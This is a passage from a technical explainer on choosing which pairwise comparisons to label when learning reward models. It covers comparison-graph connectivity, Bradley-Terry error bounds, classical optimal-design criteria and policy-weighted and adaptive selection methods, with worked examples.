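In the complete graph, the direct wire between two responses has conductance 5. Eight two-step routes also connect them, and each has conductance 2.5 because it consists of two wires in series. The eight intermediate responses are all at the same voltage, so no current flows between them. The total conductance is therefore 5 + 8 × 2.5 = 25, and the resistance is 0.04 for every pair. The total variance is 45 × 0.04 / 10 = 0.18.

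In the star, the resistance is 0.04 between the centre and each outer response, and 0.08 between two outer responses. There are 9 pairs that include the centre and 36 that don't, so the total variance is (9 × 0.04 + 36 × 0.08) / 10 = 0.324.

**Chain.** Responses j steps apart have a resistance of 0.04j, and there are 10 − j such pairs. The sum of j(10 − j) for j from 1 to 9 is 165, so the total variance is 0.04 × 165 / 10 = 0.66.

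| Design | Standard error of a gap | Spectral gap λ₂ | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 0.20 for every pair | 50 | 0.18 |
| Star | 0.20 to the centre, 0.28 otherwise | 25 | 0.32 |
| Chain | 0.20 for neighbours, 0.60 for the two ends | 2.4 | 0.66 |

In the complete graph, only a fifth of the information about any gap comes from comparing the two responses directly. The rest comes from comparisons involving the other eight. To match the complete graph's total variance, the star would need 1,620 labels and the chain 3,300. The chain's disadvantage grows with the number of responses. With 100 responses, the star needs about twice as many labels as the complete graph, and the chain about 34 times as many.

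Learned rewards are also less accurate when few labels connect two groups of responses, even if each group has many labels within it. Suppose the developer splits the ten responses into two groups of five, compares every pair within each group, and compares only one pair across the groups. Spreading the 900 labels evenly over these 21 pairs gives a total variance of 0.46. Raising the cross-group pair from 43 labels to 167 lowers it to 0.32, even though each of the other 20 pairs drops to about 37.

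### What holds for every connected graph

In all three designs, the estimated gap between any two responses the developer compared has a standard error of 0.20. The designs differ only in how well they estimate the other gaps.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a general version of this. For any connected graph with d responses and n labels, the mean squared error of the reward gaps, averaged over the collected comparisons, is of order d/n. With enough labels, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Zhu and colleagues' bound limits the same prediction-type error.

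The squared error in the rewards themselves does depend on the graph. Shah and colleagues bound it by a constant times d/(λ̄₂n), where λ̄₂ is the spectral gap of the Laplacian with weights m_ab/n. The Laplacian's eigenvalues add up to 2 and one of them is zero, so λ̄₂ is at most 2/(d − 1). The best possible error is therefore of order d²/n, which the complete graph and the star both achieve. The worst-case error is between order d³/n and order d⁴/n for the chain and for the barbell, which is two fully compared groups joined by a single pair. In simulations with six ways of generating the true rewards, the complete graph and the star had the smallest errors, and the chain and the barbell had the largest.

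The constants in these results depend on the range of the rewards, and the worst-case error is unbounded if the range is unbounded. The complete graph also needs at least one label for each of its d(d − 1)/2 pairs, which can be impractical. For small budgets, Shah and colleagues recommend an expander, a graph with few lines per response but no weakly linked groups. Its error is also of order d²/n.

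The range for the chain is wide, from d³/n to d⁴/n, because the spectral gap describes only the worst-estimated direction. In a chain, that direction is a gradual change in reward from one end to the other, and the data determine most other directions much better. The total variance of the ten-response chain is 0.66, whereas it would be 9/2.4, or about 3.7, if all nine directions were as bad as the worst.

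Bounds based on resistance avoid this exaggeration. In *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) compare every linked pair k times and measure the relative error in the exponentials of the rewards. They show that, for large k, this error shrinks like √(R/k), where R is a resistance of the graph with a unit resistor on each line. Their upper bound uses the largest or the average resistance over pairs, their lower bound uses the average, and the two match except for logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the range of rewards. For a chain, their bound grows like √d, while an earlier bound based on a spectral gap grew like d². Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo (2021), in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs*, note that a follow-up by Hendrickx's group bounds the squared error using the sum of all the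 1/λ terms, which is always smaller than d/λ₂.

The method of Hendrickx and colleagues takes the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses for each pair, so it fails if one response in a pair wins every comparison between the two. Chen observes that this rules the method out for sparse data, where many pairs have only one or two labels.

### A second source of error

Resistance describes the random error in a gap but ignores the curvature of the logistic function. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, account for both. If the range of rewards is bounded and λ₂ grows faster than (log d)², then with high probability every pair satisfies

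|error in the gap between a and b| ≲ √(R_ab log d) + (log d)²/λ₂,

where ≲ hides a constant that depends on the range of rewards. The first term is specific to the pair. The second is the same for all pairs and depends on how well connected the whole graph is. Earlier bounds of this kind needed extra conditions, such as limits on how unevenly comparisons were spread over the responses.

Their clearest example has two responses with true rewards log 2 and −log 2. Labellers never compare them with each other but compare each of them k times with every one of d − 2 other responses, whose rewards are 0. The error in the estimated gap between the two is approximately

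3Z/√((d − 2)k) + 3/(4k),

where Z is a standard normal variable. With 2,048 responses and k = 20, the random part has a standard deviation of only 0.015, but the estimate is also too large by about 0.038. Each intermediate response has just 40 labels, so its own reward is uncertain, and the curvature of the logistic function turns that uncertainty into a slight overestimate of the gap. Adding more intermediate responses shrinks the random part and leaves the bias unchanged. Only more labels on each pair reduce the bias. A standard 95% interval for this gap would usually miss the true value.

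In a less artificial network, the bias was small. Han, Luo and Xu took the schedule of 124,005 professional tennis matches among 1,076 players and simulated new results from a fitted Bradley-Terry model. Some players had 21 matches and others more than 1,500. For the nine pairs they examined closely, the 95% intervals contained the true gap in 93.6% to 96.4% of simulations, even though four of the pairs had never played each other.

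They also derive an approximation for well-connected graphs in which no pair meets more than once. When the responses are equally good, the variance of the estimated gap between responses a and b is about 4/n_a + 4/n_b, where n_a and n_b are the numbers of labels involving each response. The variance therefore depends mainly on how often each response appeared in any comparison, and hardly at all on whether labellers compared a and b directly.

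### How much depends on the Bradley-Terry model

Indirect comparisons work only because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that reward gaps add up. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. Each pair has odds of 1.5 to 1, so the model implies odds of 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance, that A beats C. A weaker assumption, called strong stochastic transitivity, is that the probability of beating a response never falls as that response gets worse. Under this assumption, A could beat C anywhere from 60% to 100% of the time, and no number of labels on the first two pairs would narrow the range.

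*Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows that unlimited labels on a connected graph recover every choice probability in the Bradley-Terry model, but that under the weaker assumption of strong stochastic transitivity, many connected graphs leave a large error however many labels are collected. Assigning responses to positions in the graph at random makes accurate estimation possible for commonly used graphs, because the missing pairs are then unlikely to follow the ranking in a way that causes large errors.

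If people's choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, the choice of pairs affects the learned rewards themselves as well as their precision. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fit converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest, on average over the comparisons in the dataset, to the true choice probabilities. Two developers who compare the same responses in different pairs can therefore learn different rewards, however many labels they collect.

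### Prompts as separate pieces of the graph

Preference datasets for language models are almost completely disconnected. Labellers normally compare responses to the same prompt, so the graph of comparisons has at least one piece per prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that each response in a typical dataset appears in only one comparison, which gives N/2 comparisons for N responses. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between competing models' answers. It had more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model.

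A typical preference dataset would be useless for fitting a model with one parameter per response. Each piece of the graph would be a single pair with a single label, which violates Ford's condition, so the winner's estimated advantage would be infinite. Connecting 10,000 responses by pairing them at random across the whole dataset would take about 46,000 comparisons, while the usual dataset of that size has 5,000.

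When responses to different prompts share features, the comparison graph doesn't have to be connected, but the feature differences between compared responses have to cover every direction in which future pairs will differ. Suppose the two responses to one prompt differ by z = (1, 0) and the two responses to another differ by z = (1, 1). Enough labels on pairs like the first determine θ₁, and enough on pairs like the second determine θ₁ + θ₂. Subtracting gives θ₂, which predicts the choice on a third prompt where z = (0, 1), even though the three prompts have no response in common. But comparing all 45 pairs of ten responses to one prompt gives no information about the weight on accuracy if all ten are equally accurate.

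Wang and colleagues use both approaches. They score individual questions, and they also fit a model to 514 questions. The model's parameters belong to features, such as whether an honest answer would be unwelcome, so questions that were never compared with each other can contribute to the same estimate.

This kind of link assumes that a feature has the same value on every prompt. If a cautious tone is welcome in medical advice but irritating in a recipe, labels on one will mislead the model about the other. Shared features also leave the constant for each prompt undetermined. Comparing responses to different prompts would give direct evidence about these constants, and Sun and colleagues have tested such comparisons.

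Pukdee and colleagues define a measure of connectivity that covers both cases. It uses a ratio that can be computed for any two reward functions the model could represent. The numerator is the mean squared difference between their reward gaps on the compared pairs, and the denominator is how much the functions differ on the responses of interest, ignoring any constant for each prompt. The connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take. A low value means that two reward functions can have similar reward gaps on the compared pairs and still differ on the responses of interest. With one parameter per response, the measure is equivalent to the spectral gap. With linear features, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, much like the coverage measure for Zhu and colleagues' bound.

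To test the measure on real data, they trained a linear reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets, using fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four models on pairs from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, treating another reward model's preferences as correct. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, and SHP comes from Reddit discussions. The margin in the table is the size of the learned reward gaps.

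| Training data | Connectivity to the test pairs (× 10⁻⁴) | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |

The two datasets with low connectivity have the lowest accuracy, even though their margins are larger than SHP's. But SHP has the highest connectivity and still does worse than UltraFeedback, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to SHP's smaller margins. UltraFeedback also benefits from coming from the same source as the test pairs, and four datasets are too few to separate these explanations. In their synthetic experiments, which varied connectivity while holding the true reward fixed, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity was not always enough to make it good. Choosing comparisons to maximise connectivity improved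 accuracy only when the true reward gaps were large.

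## Deciding which error a dataset should minimise

No set of comparisons is most informative for every purpose. In the earlier example with two features and 100 labels, the 90/10 split was better than the even split for θ₁ and worse for θ₂.

One information matrix is better than another outright only if it gives a variance at least as small in every direction. This sometimes happens, as when the design that used (1, 1) and (1, −1) beat the even split for every possible reward gap. Usually, though, each of two designs gives a smaller variance in some directions, and somebody has to decide which directions matter. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) points out that an algorithm can't maximise an information matrix until someone turns it into a single number by weighting its components. The rule for doing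 so is called the optimality criterion.

### Three classical criteria

The usual criteria have a geometric meaning. The parameter values that fit the data about as well as θ̂ fill an ellipsoid,

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ I (θ − θ̂) ≤ c,

where I is the information matrix and c depends on the confidence level. The ellipsoid is long in the directions that the comparisons determine poorly. If λ is an eigenvalue of I, the corresponding half-axis has length √(c/λ).

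| Criterion | What the design does | Effect on the ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimality | Maximises det I | Smallest volume |
| A-optimality | Minimises tr(I⁻¹) | Smallest sum of squared half-axes |
| G-optimality | Minimises the largest zᵀI⁻¹z over the candidate pairs | Smallest width in the worst candidate direction |
| V-optimality | Minimises tr(V I⁻¹) for a chosen matrix V | Smallest weighted sum of squared widths |

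D-optimality maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which is the product of its eigenvalues, so doubling the information in a well-known direction improves the criterion as much as doubling it in a poorly known one. A-optimality minimises the sum of the parameters' squared standard errors, so the worst-estimated parameters contribute most. G-optimality minimises the largest variance of an estimated reward gap, zᵀI⁻¹z. V-optimality lets the developer specify which errors matter. Schacht and colleagues, who personalise an image generator, build V from embeddings of the prompts they want to personalise.

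These criteria can lead to different datasets even in a small problem. Suppose a developer can compare pairs with z = (1, 0) or pairs with z = (0, 1/3), has 100 labels, and every label has variance 0.25. The best split is 50/50 under both D-optimality and G-optimality. Under A-optimality, it is 25 labels for the first kind of pair and 75 for the second, because a short feature difference gives little information about its weight and A-optimality counts the variances of both weights equally. Compared with the 50/50 split, this lowers the sum of squared standard errors from 0.80 to 0.64 but doubles the largest variance of a reward gap from 0.08 to 0.16.

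If the developer now measures the second feature in units a third as large, the difference becomes (0, 1) and the A-optimal split becomes 50/50, even though the responses and labellers are the same. The D-optimal split doesn't change, because a change of units multiplies the determinant of every design by the same constant. The features inside a language model have no natural units, so minimising plain parameter error is hard to justify there.

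### The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem

That D-optimality and G-optimality agreed in this example was no accident. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two coincide when every label is equally noisy. Let π(z) be the share of labels that goes to candidate z, and let

M = Σ π(z) z zᵀ

be the average of z zᵀ under the design. If the candidates span all d dimensions, the theorem says that these three statements are equivalent:

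- The design maximises det M.
- The design minimises the largest value of zᵀM⁻¹z over the candidates.
- That largest value equals d.

Most of the proof is short. The average of zᵀM⁻¹z over the design is tr(M⁻¹M) = d for any design, so the largest value is at least d. This quantity is also the rate at which log det M grows as z receives more weight. If some candidate had a value above d, shifting labels towards it would increase the determinant, so no such candidate exists at the maximum. Because log det M is concave, a design that no small shift can improve is the best one overall.

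The set of all v with vᵀM⁻¹v ≤ d is then the smallest ellipsoid centred at zero that contains every candidate, and the design allocates labels only to candidates on its surface.

The ten-response example has nine free parameters, 900 labels and a label variance of 0.25, so in any design the least precisely estimated gap has a variance of at least 9 / (900 × 0.25) = 0.04. The complete graph achieves this minimum for every pair, so it is both D-optimal and G-optimal, unlike the star and the chain.

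The theorem also leads to a practical algorithm, known as Frank-Wolfe, which needs no labels:

1. Start with equal shares for all candidates.
2. Compute zᵀM⁻¹z for each candidate.
3. Move some weight to the candidate with the largest value.
4. Repeat until the largest value is close to d.

There is always an optimal design that uses at most d(d + 1)/2 different pairs, where d is the number of features. This limit is 666 pairs for 36 features, but 8.4 million for the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, which is too many to reduce the work.

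Unequal label variances weaken the equivalence. The theorem then applies to the vectors √σ'(θ⋆·z) z, and the D-optimal design minimises the largest value of σ'(θ⋆·z) zᵀI⁻¹z. The factor σ'(θ⋆·z) is small for a pair with very unequal rewards, so the estimate of that pair's reward gap can still have a large variance. The two applications to preference data below avoid this by replacing the label variance with a constant lower bound.

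### A guarantee for the worst-served prompt

*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to reward learning. Its method, ODPO, starts from a pool of prompts with several responses each, computes the feature difference between every two responses to the same prompt, and runs the Frank-Wolfe algorithm to decide how many labels each pair should get. People then label the pairs in one batch, and the developer fits θ̂ once.

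ODPO controls an error called simple regret. For each prompt, the shortfall is the true reward of the best response in the pool minus the true reward of the response that the fitted model ranks highest. Simple regret is the largest shortfall over all prompts. It measures the value lost by a system that picks the top-scoring response, with no KL penalty.

To see why G-optimality is the right tool, let a⋆ be the feature vector of the best response to the worst-served prompt and â that of the response the model picks. The model scores â at least as high as a⋆, so

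θ⋆·(a⋆ − â) ≤ (θ⋆ − θ̂)·(a⋆ − â) ≤ ‖θ⋆ − θ̂‖_V · ‖a⋆ − â‖_(V⁻¹),

where V is the sum of z zᵀ over the labels, plus a small multiple of the identity. The first factor is the error norm from Zhu and colleagues' bound, and it is of order √d whichever pairs people compare. Only the second factor depends on the design. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem limits it to about √(d/n), so with n labels the regret is of order d/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor.

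Scheid and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than d/√n in the worst case, given at least 16 features and at least d² labels. This establishes how the error scales, but not how many labels a developer should buy, because the constant is 30 in the upper bound and about 0.0017 in the lower bound. Their assumptions already limit regret to at most 2, and with 16 features the upper bound on expected regret drops below that only after about 950,000 labels. The paper has no experiments that might show where real problems fall between the two bounds.

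The guarantee also requires the whole pool to be available in advance. Scheid and colleagues show that every method can fail if prompts arrive one at a time. In their example, the responses to every prompt but the last differ only in one direction, and the responses to the last prompt differ in another, so any method can collect only one label about the second direction.

### Ranking several answers at once

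Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, study the case where a developer chooses questions and people rank all K answers to each. Each question then contributes a matrix Aᵢ, whose columns are the feature differences between its answers. They prove that the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem still holds with tr(AᵢᵀM⁻¹Aᵢ) in place of zᵀM⁻¹z, and call their method Dope, for D-optimal preference elicitation.

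Mukherjee and colleagues measure error in two ways. One is the prediction error, which is the sum of the squared errors in the reward gaps for the worst question. They bound it by a constant times K⁶d²/n, plus a small term for the confidence level. Choosing questions uniformly doesn't guarantee this bound. If only one of the L questions gives information about some feature, the same argument gives an error of order dL/n, which is about 56 times larger than d²/n with 2,000 questions and 36 features. The factor K⁶ comes from an earlier bound that they suspect is loose.

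The ranking loss is the number of pairs that the fitted model puts in the wrong order. For a pair with true gap Δ, they bound the chance of a mistake by

exp(−Δ²n / (CK⁴d) + d),

so the bound says nothing until n exceeds CK⁴d²/Δ². Close pairs therefore dominate the ranking loss, whereas a D-optimal design tries to estimate every gap about equally well, including large gaps whose order is already obvious. Mukherjee and colleagues concede that their design may not be optimal for ranking. Unlike Scheid and colleagues, they have no matching lower bound.

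In their experiments, Dope nevertheless ranked better than the alternatives. They took 2,000 questions from each of two datasets, reduced the text embeddings to a small number of features, fitted θ⋆ to the recorded preferences, and simulated new rankings from it.

| Data | Answers per question | Features | Rankings Dope needed | Rankings the closest rival needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 4 | 36 | 60 | 100 |
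| Nectar | 5 | 100 | 150 | 500 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 36 | 300 | 1,000 |

Uniform selection was among the methods that performed closest to Dope on the Anthropic data. On Nectar, the closest was APO, an adaptive method that repeatedly targets the pair whose order is most uncertain. The savings are large, but the simulated labellers followed the assumed choice model exactly, and the reward was linear in the same few features that Dope used. The experiments also did not include training a language model on the results.

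### Weighting errors by what they cost the policy

Han and colleagues take into account how often the final policy will produce a given response, which neither of these methods does. They start from the loss of value J(π⋆) − J(π̂) of a policy trained with DPO and work backwards to the comparisons.

Their starting point is an exact identity, which comes from substituting the formula for the best policy π⋆ into the definition of J:

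J(π⋆) − J(π) = β E[KL(π, π⋆)],

where the average is over prompts. The loss is β times the divergence between the trained policy and the best one. If Δ = θ̂ − θ⋆ is small, a second-order expansion gives

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≈ (β/2) ΔᵀFΔ.

Here F is the policy's Fisher matrix, which measures how much the policy's output probabilities change when θ changes. When the policy's log-probabilities are linear in the features, up to normalisation, F is the covariance of the features across the best policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. An error in a feature's weight therefore matters only if the policy's likely responses to the same prompt differ in that feature.

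The design enters through M, now the average of g gᵀ over the compared pairs, where g is the difference between the two gradients of the implicit reward. The main theorem bounds the loss on both sides by the same trace:

(β / 2n) tr(FM⁻¹) ≤ loss of value ≤ (Ck / δn) tr(FM⁻¹).

In this formula, k is the number of directions that comparisons can reveal, and C is a constant. The upper bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ once n is large enough. The lower bound is an average over possible values of θ⋆, so strictly the trace on that side is averaged too.

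The proof of the upper bound applies an argument similar to Zhu and colleagues' to the DPO loss, and shows that ΔᵀMΔ is at most a multiple of k/n. The quantity of interest, ΔᵀFΔ, is at most tr(FM⁻¹) times ΔᵀMΔ. The lower bound uses the van Trees inequality, a relative of the Cramér–Rao bound that averages over a prior for θ⋆ and so also applies to biased estimators. It shows that no method of fitting a policy to these labels can get closer to π⋆ than a limit set by tr(FM⁻¹).

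Han and colleagues call the bounds matching, and they do match in how they depend on the design and on n, but their constants are far apart. With k = 4,096 and δ = 0.05, the factor k/δ alone is about 82,000, so we can't use the theorem to tell which of two designs is better if their traces differ by a factor of two. The large-sample approximation from earlier is a stronger reason to trust the criterion. If the covariance of θ̂ is I⁻¹, the expected loss is (β/2) tr(F I⁻¹), with no factor of k, so the extra k probably comes from the method of proof.

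This approximation also shows that the criterion leaves out the label-variance weight σ', which appears in the information matrix I but not in M. Han and colleagues use the correctly weighted matrix in their proof, but then replace the weight with its maximum of 0.25 for the lower bound and its minimum for the upper. As a result, their criterion scores a comparison with a reward gap of 3 as highly as one with a gap of 0 and the same g, although its label is far less informative. It also favours large feature differences without accounting for the wide reward gaps that often come with them. Suppose two directions matter equally to the policy, and the available pairs have a gap of 0 in one and 3 in the other. The criterion splits the labels evenly, which gives an expected loss 16% higher than the best split, with about 30% of labels in the first direction and 70% in the second. Leaving out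 the weight hardly matters if all the gaps are small.

They assume that, for every prompt and every direction that comparisons could reveal, the pool contains two responses that differ in that direction. A language model with thousands of features can't meet this condition with eight responses per prompt, because those responses differ in at most seven independent directions. The argument seems to need the condition to hold only on average over prompts, which is more plausible.

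The formula also depends on θ⋆, which is unknown before labelling. Han and colleagues instead compute F and M at the reference policy and prove that the resulting design is nearly optimal if the best policy is close enough to the reference. In the linear case M doesn't depend on θ, so only F has to be guessed.

### A worked example

Suppose the comparisons available to a developer fall into two independent directions with equal label variance, and the policy's value weights squared errors in the first direction nine times as heavily. If a share p of the labels goes to the first direction, the weighted error is proportional to

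9/p + 1/(1 − p).

D-optimality ignores the weights and maximises p(1 − p), so it splits the labels evenly (p = 0.5) and gives a weighted error of 18 + 2 = 20. The policy-weighted criterion minimises the weighted error. The best shares are proportional to the square roots of the weights, 3 to 1, so p = 0.75 and the error is 12 + 4 = 16, which is a fifth lower. An even split would need 25% more labels to reach the same error.

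The square root keeps the reallocation moderate. A direction that matters nine times as much gets only three times as many labels, because each additional label in the same direction helps less than the one before.

The arithmetic is the same as in the A-optimality example, where a feature difference a third as long also led to a three-to-one split. The weights here come from the policy rather than from an arbitrary choice of units. Changing the units changes F and M together and leaves tr(FM⁻¹) unchanged.

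The approximation behind F holds only for small errors, however, and it can be far off in the flattery example. Suppose the plain and flattering responses have true rewards of 2 and −1, β is 1, and the reference policy gives both responses the same probability. The best policy flatters only 5% of the time, so F puts little weight on the difference between the two responses. For the fitted θ̂ = (2, 0), the quadratic formula predicts a loss of 0.36, while the true loss is 1.66. Computing F at the reference policy, where flattery is still common, gives a predicted loss of 2.0. Han and colleagues present this as a substitute for using the unknown θ⋆, but it may also be the safer choice when errors are large.

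### Experiments with the policy-weighted criterion

Han and colleagues first tested the criterion in simulations that satisfied the Bradley-Terry model. With one parameter per response, the design computed at the reference policy had almost the same loss of value as the design computed with the true parameters. Choosing pairs uniformly needed more labels. Choosing responses in proportion to their probability under the reference policy did badly and barely improved with a larger budget, because it kept comparing the same few likely responses. The simulation deliberately used true rewards that were close together, the case in which omitting the label-variance weight does least harm.

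A second simulation used 12 features and 200 prompts with 16 responses each. At every budget tested, the loss of value was 4 to 44% lower than with Dope and 58 to 61% lower than with ActiveDPO, a method that picks pairs using the reward implied by the current language model. ActiveDPO had to choose all its pairs in one batch, so it couldn't update its estimate as it normally would. The comparison with Dope is more informative because Dope also fixes its design in advance and differs mainly in the criterion. The 4 to 44% range suggests that the effect of the weights varies from very small to large.

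The experiments with language models used the last-token hidden state as φ and obtained F from a linear approximation fitted to the reference policy's log-probabilities. Frank-Wolfe then gave each candidate pair a weight, and pairs were drawn at random according to these weights.

On IMDb film reviews, they trained GPT-2-large to write positive text, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. In the first test, they generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and chose 175 prompts to label. In the second, they kept 175 prompts, generated eight responses to each, and chose one of the 28 possible pairs per prompt. The baselines took the first 175 prompts in the first test and the first two responses in the second. The second baseline is a fair comparison because the first two of eight independent samples are effectively a random pair. Over 30 independent runs of the first test and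 80 of the second, with seven values of β from 0.05 to 5, the selected data gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than the baselines.

The largest experiment used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's HH dataset of 160,800 labelled comparisons. Han and colleagues reduced the features to 128 dimensions and selected 80,400 or 96,480 comparisons (50% or 60% of the pool). GPT-4.1 then judged the trained policy's responses to 500 test prompts against the responses people had preferred in the dataset. The selected data produced a higher win rate than the baseline at both sizes and all three sampling temperatures.

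This result is weaker evidence than its scale suggests. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about two percentage points. The baseline took the first comparisons in the HH file, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness data, so if the file stores them in blocks, the baseline may have trained on an unbalanced half. HH also has only two responses per prompt, so the method was choosing prompts, and the experiment did not test, at this scale, generating many responses and labelling the best pair. The reference model had already trained on the preferred response from every comparison in the pool, so the model used to select comparisons already had some information from their labels. This could not happen with new data.

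### If the objective changes later

Preference data are often reused for policies other than the one they were collected for. HH, for example, was labelled for Anthropic's own models, and Han and colleagues reused it for Pythia. A design that minimises tr(FM⁻¹) depends on the mix of prompts, β and the reference policy. If any of these changes, F changes too, and the labels may be on the wrong comparisons.

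The table gives the worked example's weighted error for 100 labels with variance 0.25, first under the weights the developer planned for and then under two others. In the mixed design, half the labels follow each rule.

| Design | Weights 9 : 1, as planned | Weights 1 : 1 | Weights 1 : 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 75/25 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 1.49 |
| Mixed, 62.5/37.5 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1.02 |

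Compared with an even split, the 75/25 split lowers the error by 20% if the planned weights are right, raises it by 33% if the two directions matter equally, and raises it by 87% if the weights are reversed. The objection is therefore serious, but it applies only if the objective changes a good deal, since the two splits still do equally well when the weights are 3 : 1.

In two dimensions, a D-optimal design's weighted error is at most twice the best possible, whatever the weights, while the 75/25 split's can be four times the best possible. With d features and equal label variances, the limit for a D-optimal design is a factor of d. That limit is useful for ten features but not for 4,096, where treating all directions alike could waste most of the budget on directions that no policy will ever use.

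The mixed design is a sensible compromise because it keeps three-quarters of the planned gain and limits the variance of every reward gap. Half of its labels follow the D-optimal design, so no gap can have more than twice the variance it would have under that design. A developer who can name the likely later uses can instead compute F for each of them and minimise the trace using the average F. Developers who can label in several rounds can recompute the design as the policy changes. PILAF, the sampling method of Feng and colleagues, serves the same policy objective by changing which responses the model generates.

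## Choosing the next comparison from the current estimate

The information matrix contains the label variance σ'(θ⋆·z), so the best comparisons to collect depend on the parameters the developer is trying to learn. Scheid and colleagues, Mukherjee and colleagues, and Han and colleagues avoid this circularity by replacing the variance with a constant, which does little harm when all the reward gaps are small. When some gaps are large, a developer can do better by collecting some labels, using them to estimate the rewards roughly, and choosing the next comparisons from that estimate.

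### The best design depends on the rewards

Statisticians call a design locally optimal if it is best for a particular value of θ. Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model*, work out the locally D-optimal designs for four responses, each with its own reward parameter. If all four rewards are equal, the best design spreads the labels evenly over the six pairs. As the rewards move apart, some pairs become too predictable to be worth comparing. In one example, the rewards are 1.25b, b, 0.5b and 0. The best design uses five pairs once b passes about 1.4, four from about 2.1, and three from about 2.9. These three pairs are the neighbours in the ranking. For very large b, an even split over all six pairs needs twice as many labels as the best design, because half the labels in the even split go to pairs whose outcome is almost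 certain.

The chain design, which compares only neighbours, had the largest total variance of the three designs in the example with ten equally good responses. Kahle and colleagues give a condition for the chain to be D-optimal with any number of responses. If the rewards are evenly spaced, the condition holds when neighbours differ by at least about 1.06, the difference at which the better of two neighbours wins 74% of the time. A developer therefore needs some idea of the rewards to tell whether the chain is an excellent design or a poor one. The star is never D-optimal with four or more responses, whatever the rewards.

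Kahle and colleagues suggest running a small screening experiment first and then using the design that is optimal for the estimated rewards. A developer can also repeat these two steps many times.

### Estimate, design, label, repeat

One more label on a pair with feature difference z multiplies the determinant of the information matrix by 1 + σ'(θ⋆·z) zᵀI⁻¹z. Under D-optimality, the best next pair is therefore the one with the largest score

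s(z) = σ'(θ̂·z) · zᵀI⁻¹z,

where θ̂ stands in for the unknown θ⋆. The full procedure is:

1. Label a pilot batch. No estimate exists yet, so choose its pairs at random or with a design for θ = 0.
2. Fit θ̂, with a small penalty on its size, and compute I(θ̂) and its inverse.
3. Score every candidate pair and add the one with the highest score to the next batch.
4. Update the inverse as if that pair already had its label: I⁻¹ ← I⁻¹ − σ'(θ̂·z) (I⁻¹z)(I⁻¹z)ᵀ / (1 + s(z)).
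5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the batch is full.
6. Label the batch and return to step 2, until the budget runs out.

The developer can carry out step 4 before anyone labels the pair because the label doesn't appear in the information matrix. This step is a rank-one update, which takes roughly d² operations, while inverting the matrix from scratch takes roughly d³. With 4,096 features, that is about 17 million operations instead of 69 billion. The developer still has to recompute the whole matrix once per batch, because a new θ̂ changes the estimated label variance of every earlier comparison.

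### One round by hand

Suppose the labels so far give I = diag(20, 5), so I⁻¹ = diag(0.05, 0.2). The developer can choose among four kinds of pair.

| z | zᵀI⁻¹z | Score if θ̂ = (2, 0) | Score if θ̂ = (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0125 |
| (0, 1) | 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.026 | 0.0625 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

If θ̂ is (2, 0), the best choice is (0, 1). The reward gap of (1, 1) is more uncertain, but its better response has an estimated 88% chance of winning, so the label is unlikely to be a surprise. If θ̂ is (0, 0), every outcome is a coin flip and (1, 1) comes first, because it gives information about both parameters. (The table keeps I fixed to isolate the effect of θ̂ on the candidates. In practice I would change too.)

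A label on (0, 1) raises the second diagonal entry of I from 5 to 5.25 and lowers the variance of the second parameter from 0.200 to 0.190.

The table also shows how much a wrong estimate reduces the gain from the next comparison. If the true parameters are (0, 0) but the developer believes they are (2, 0), choosing (0, 1) loses a fifth of the available gain. If the true parameters are (2, 0) but the developer believes they are (0, 0), choosing (1, 1) loses almost half.

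### Outcome uncertainty and parameter uncertainty

The score multiplies two measures of uncertainty. The factor σ'(θ̂·z) measures uncertainty about which response the labeller will pick, and zᵀI⁻¹z measures uncertainty about the parameters, as far as they affect this pair's reward gap.

Outcome uncertainty alone doesn't determine how informative a comparison is. The pairs (0, 0.1) and (0, 1) both have an estimated gap of zero, so their results are equally unpredictable. But the feature difference of (0, 0.1) is a tenth as long, so a label on it provides a hundredth as much information. In text, a pair like (0, 0.1) might be two nearly identical paraphrases. Uncertainty sampling, a common heuristic that picks the pair with the smallest estimated gap, ranks the two pairs equally.

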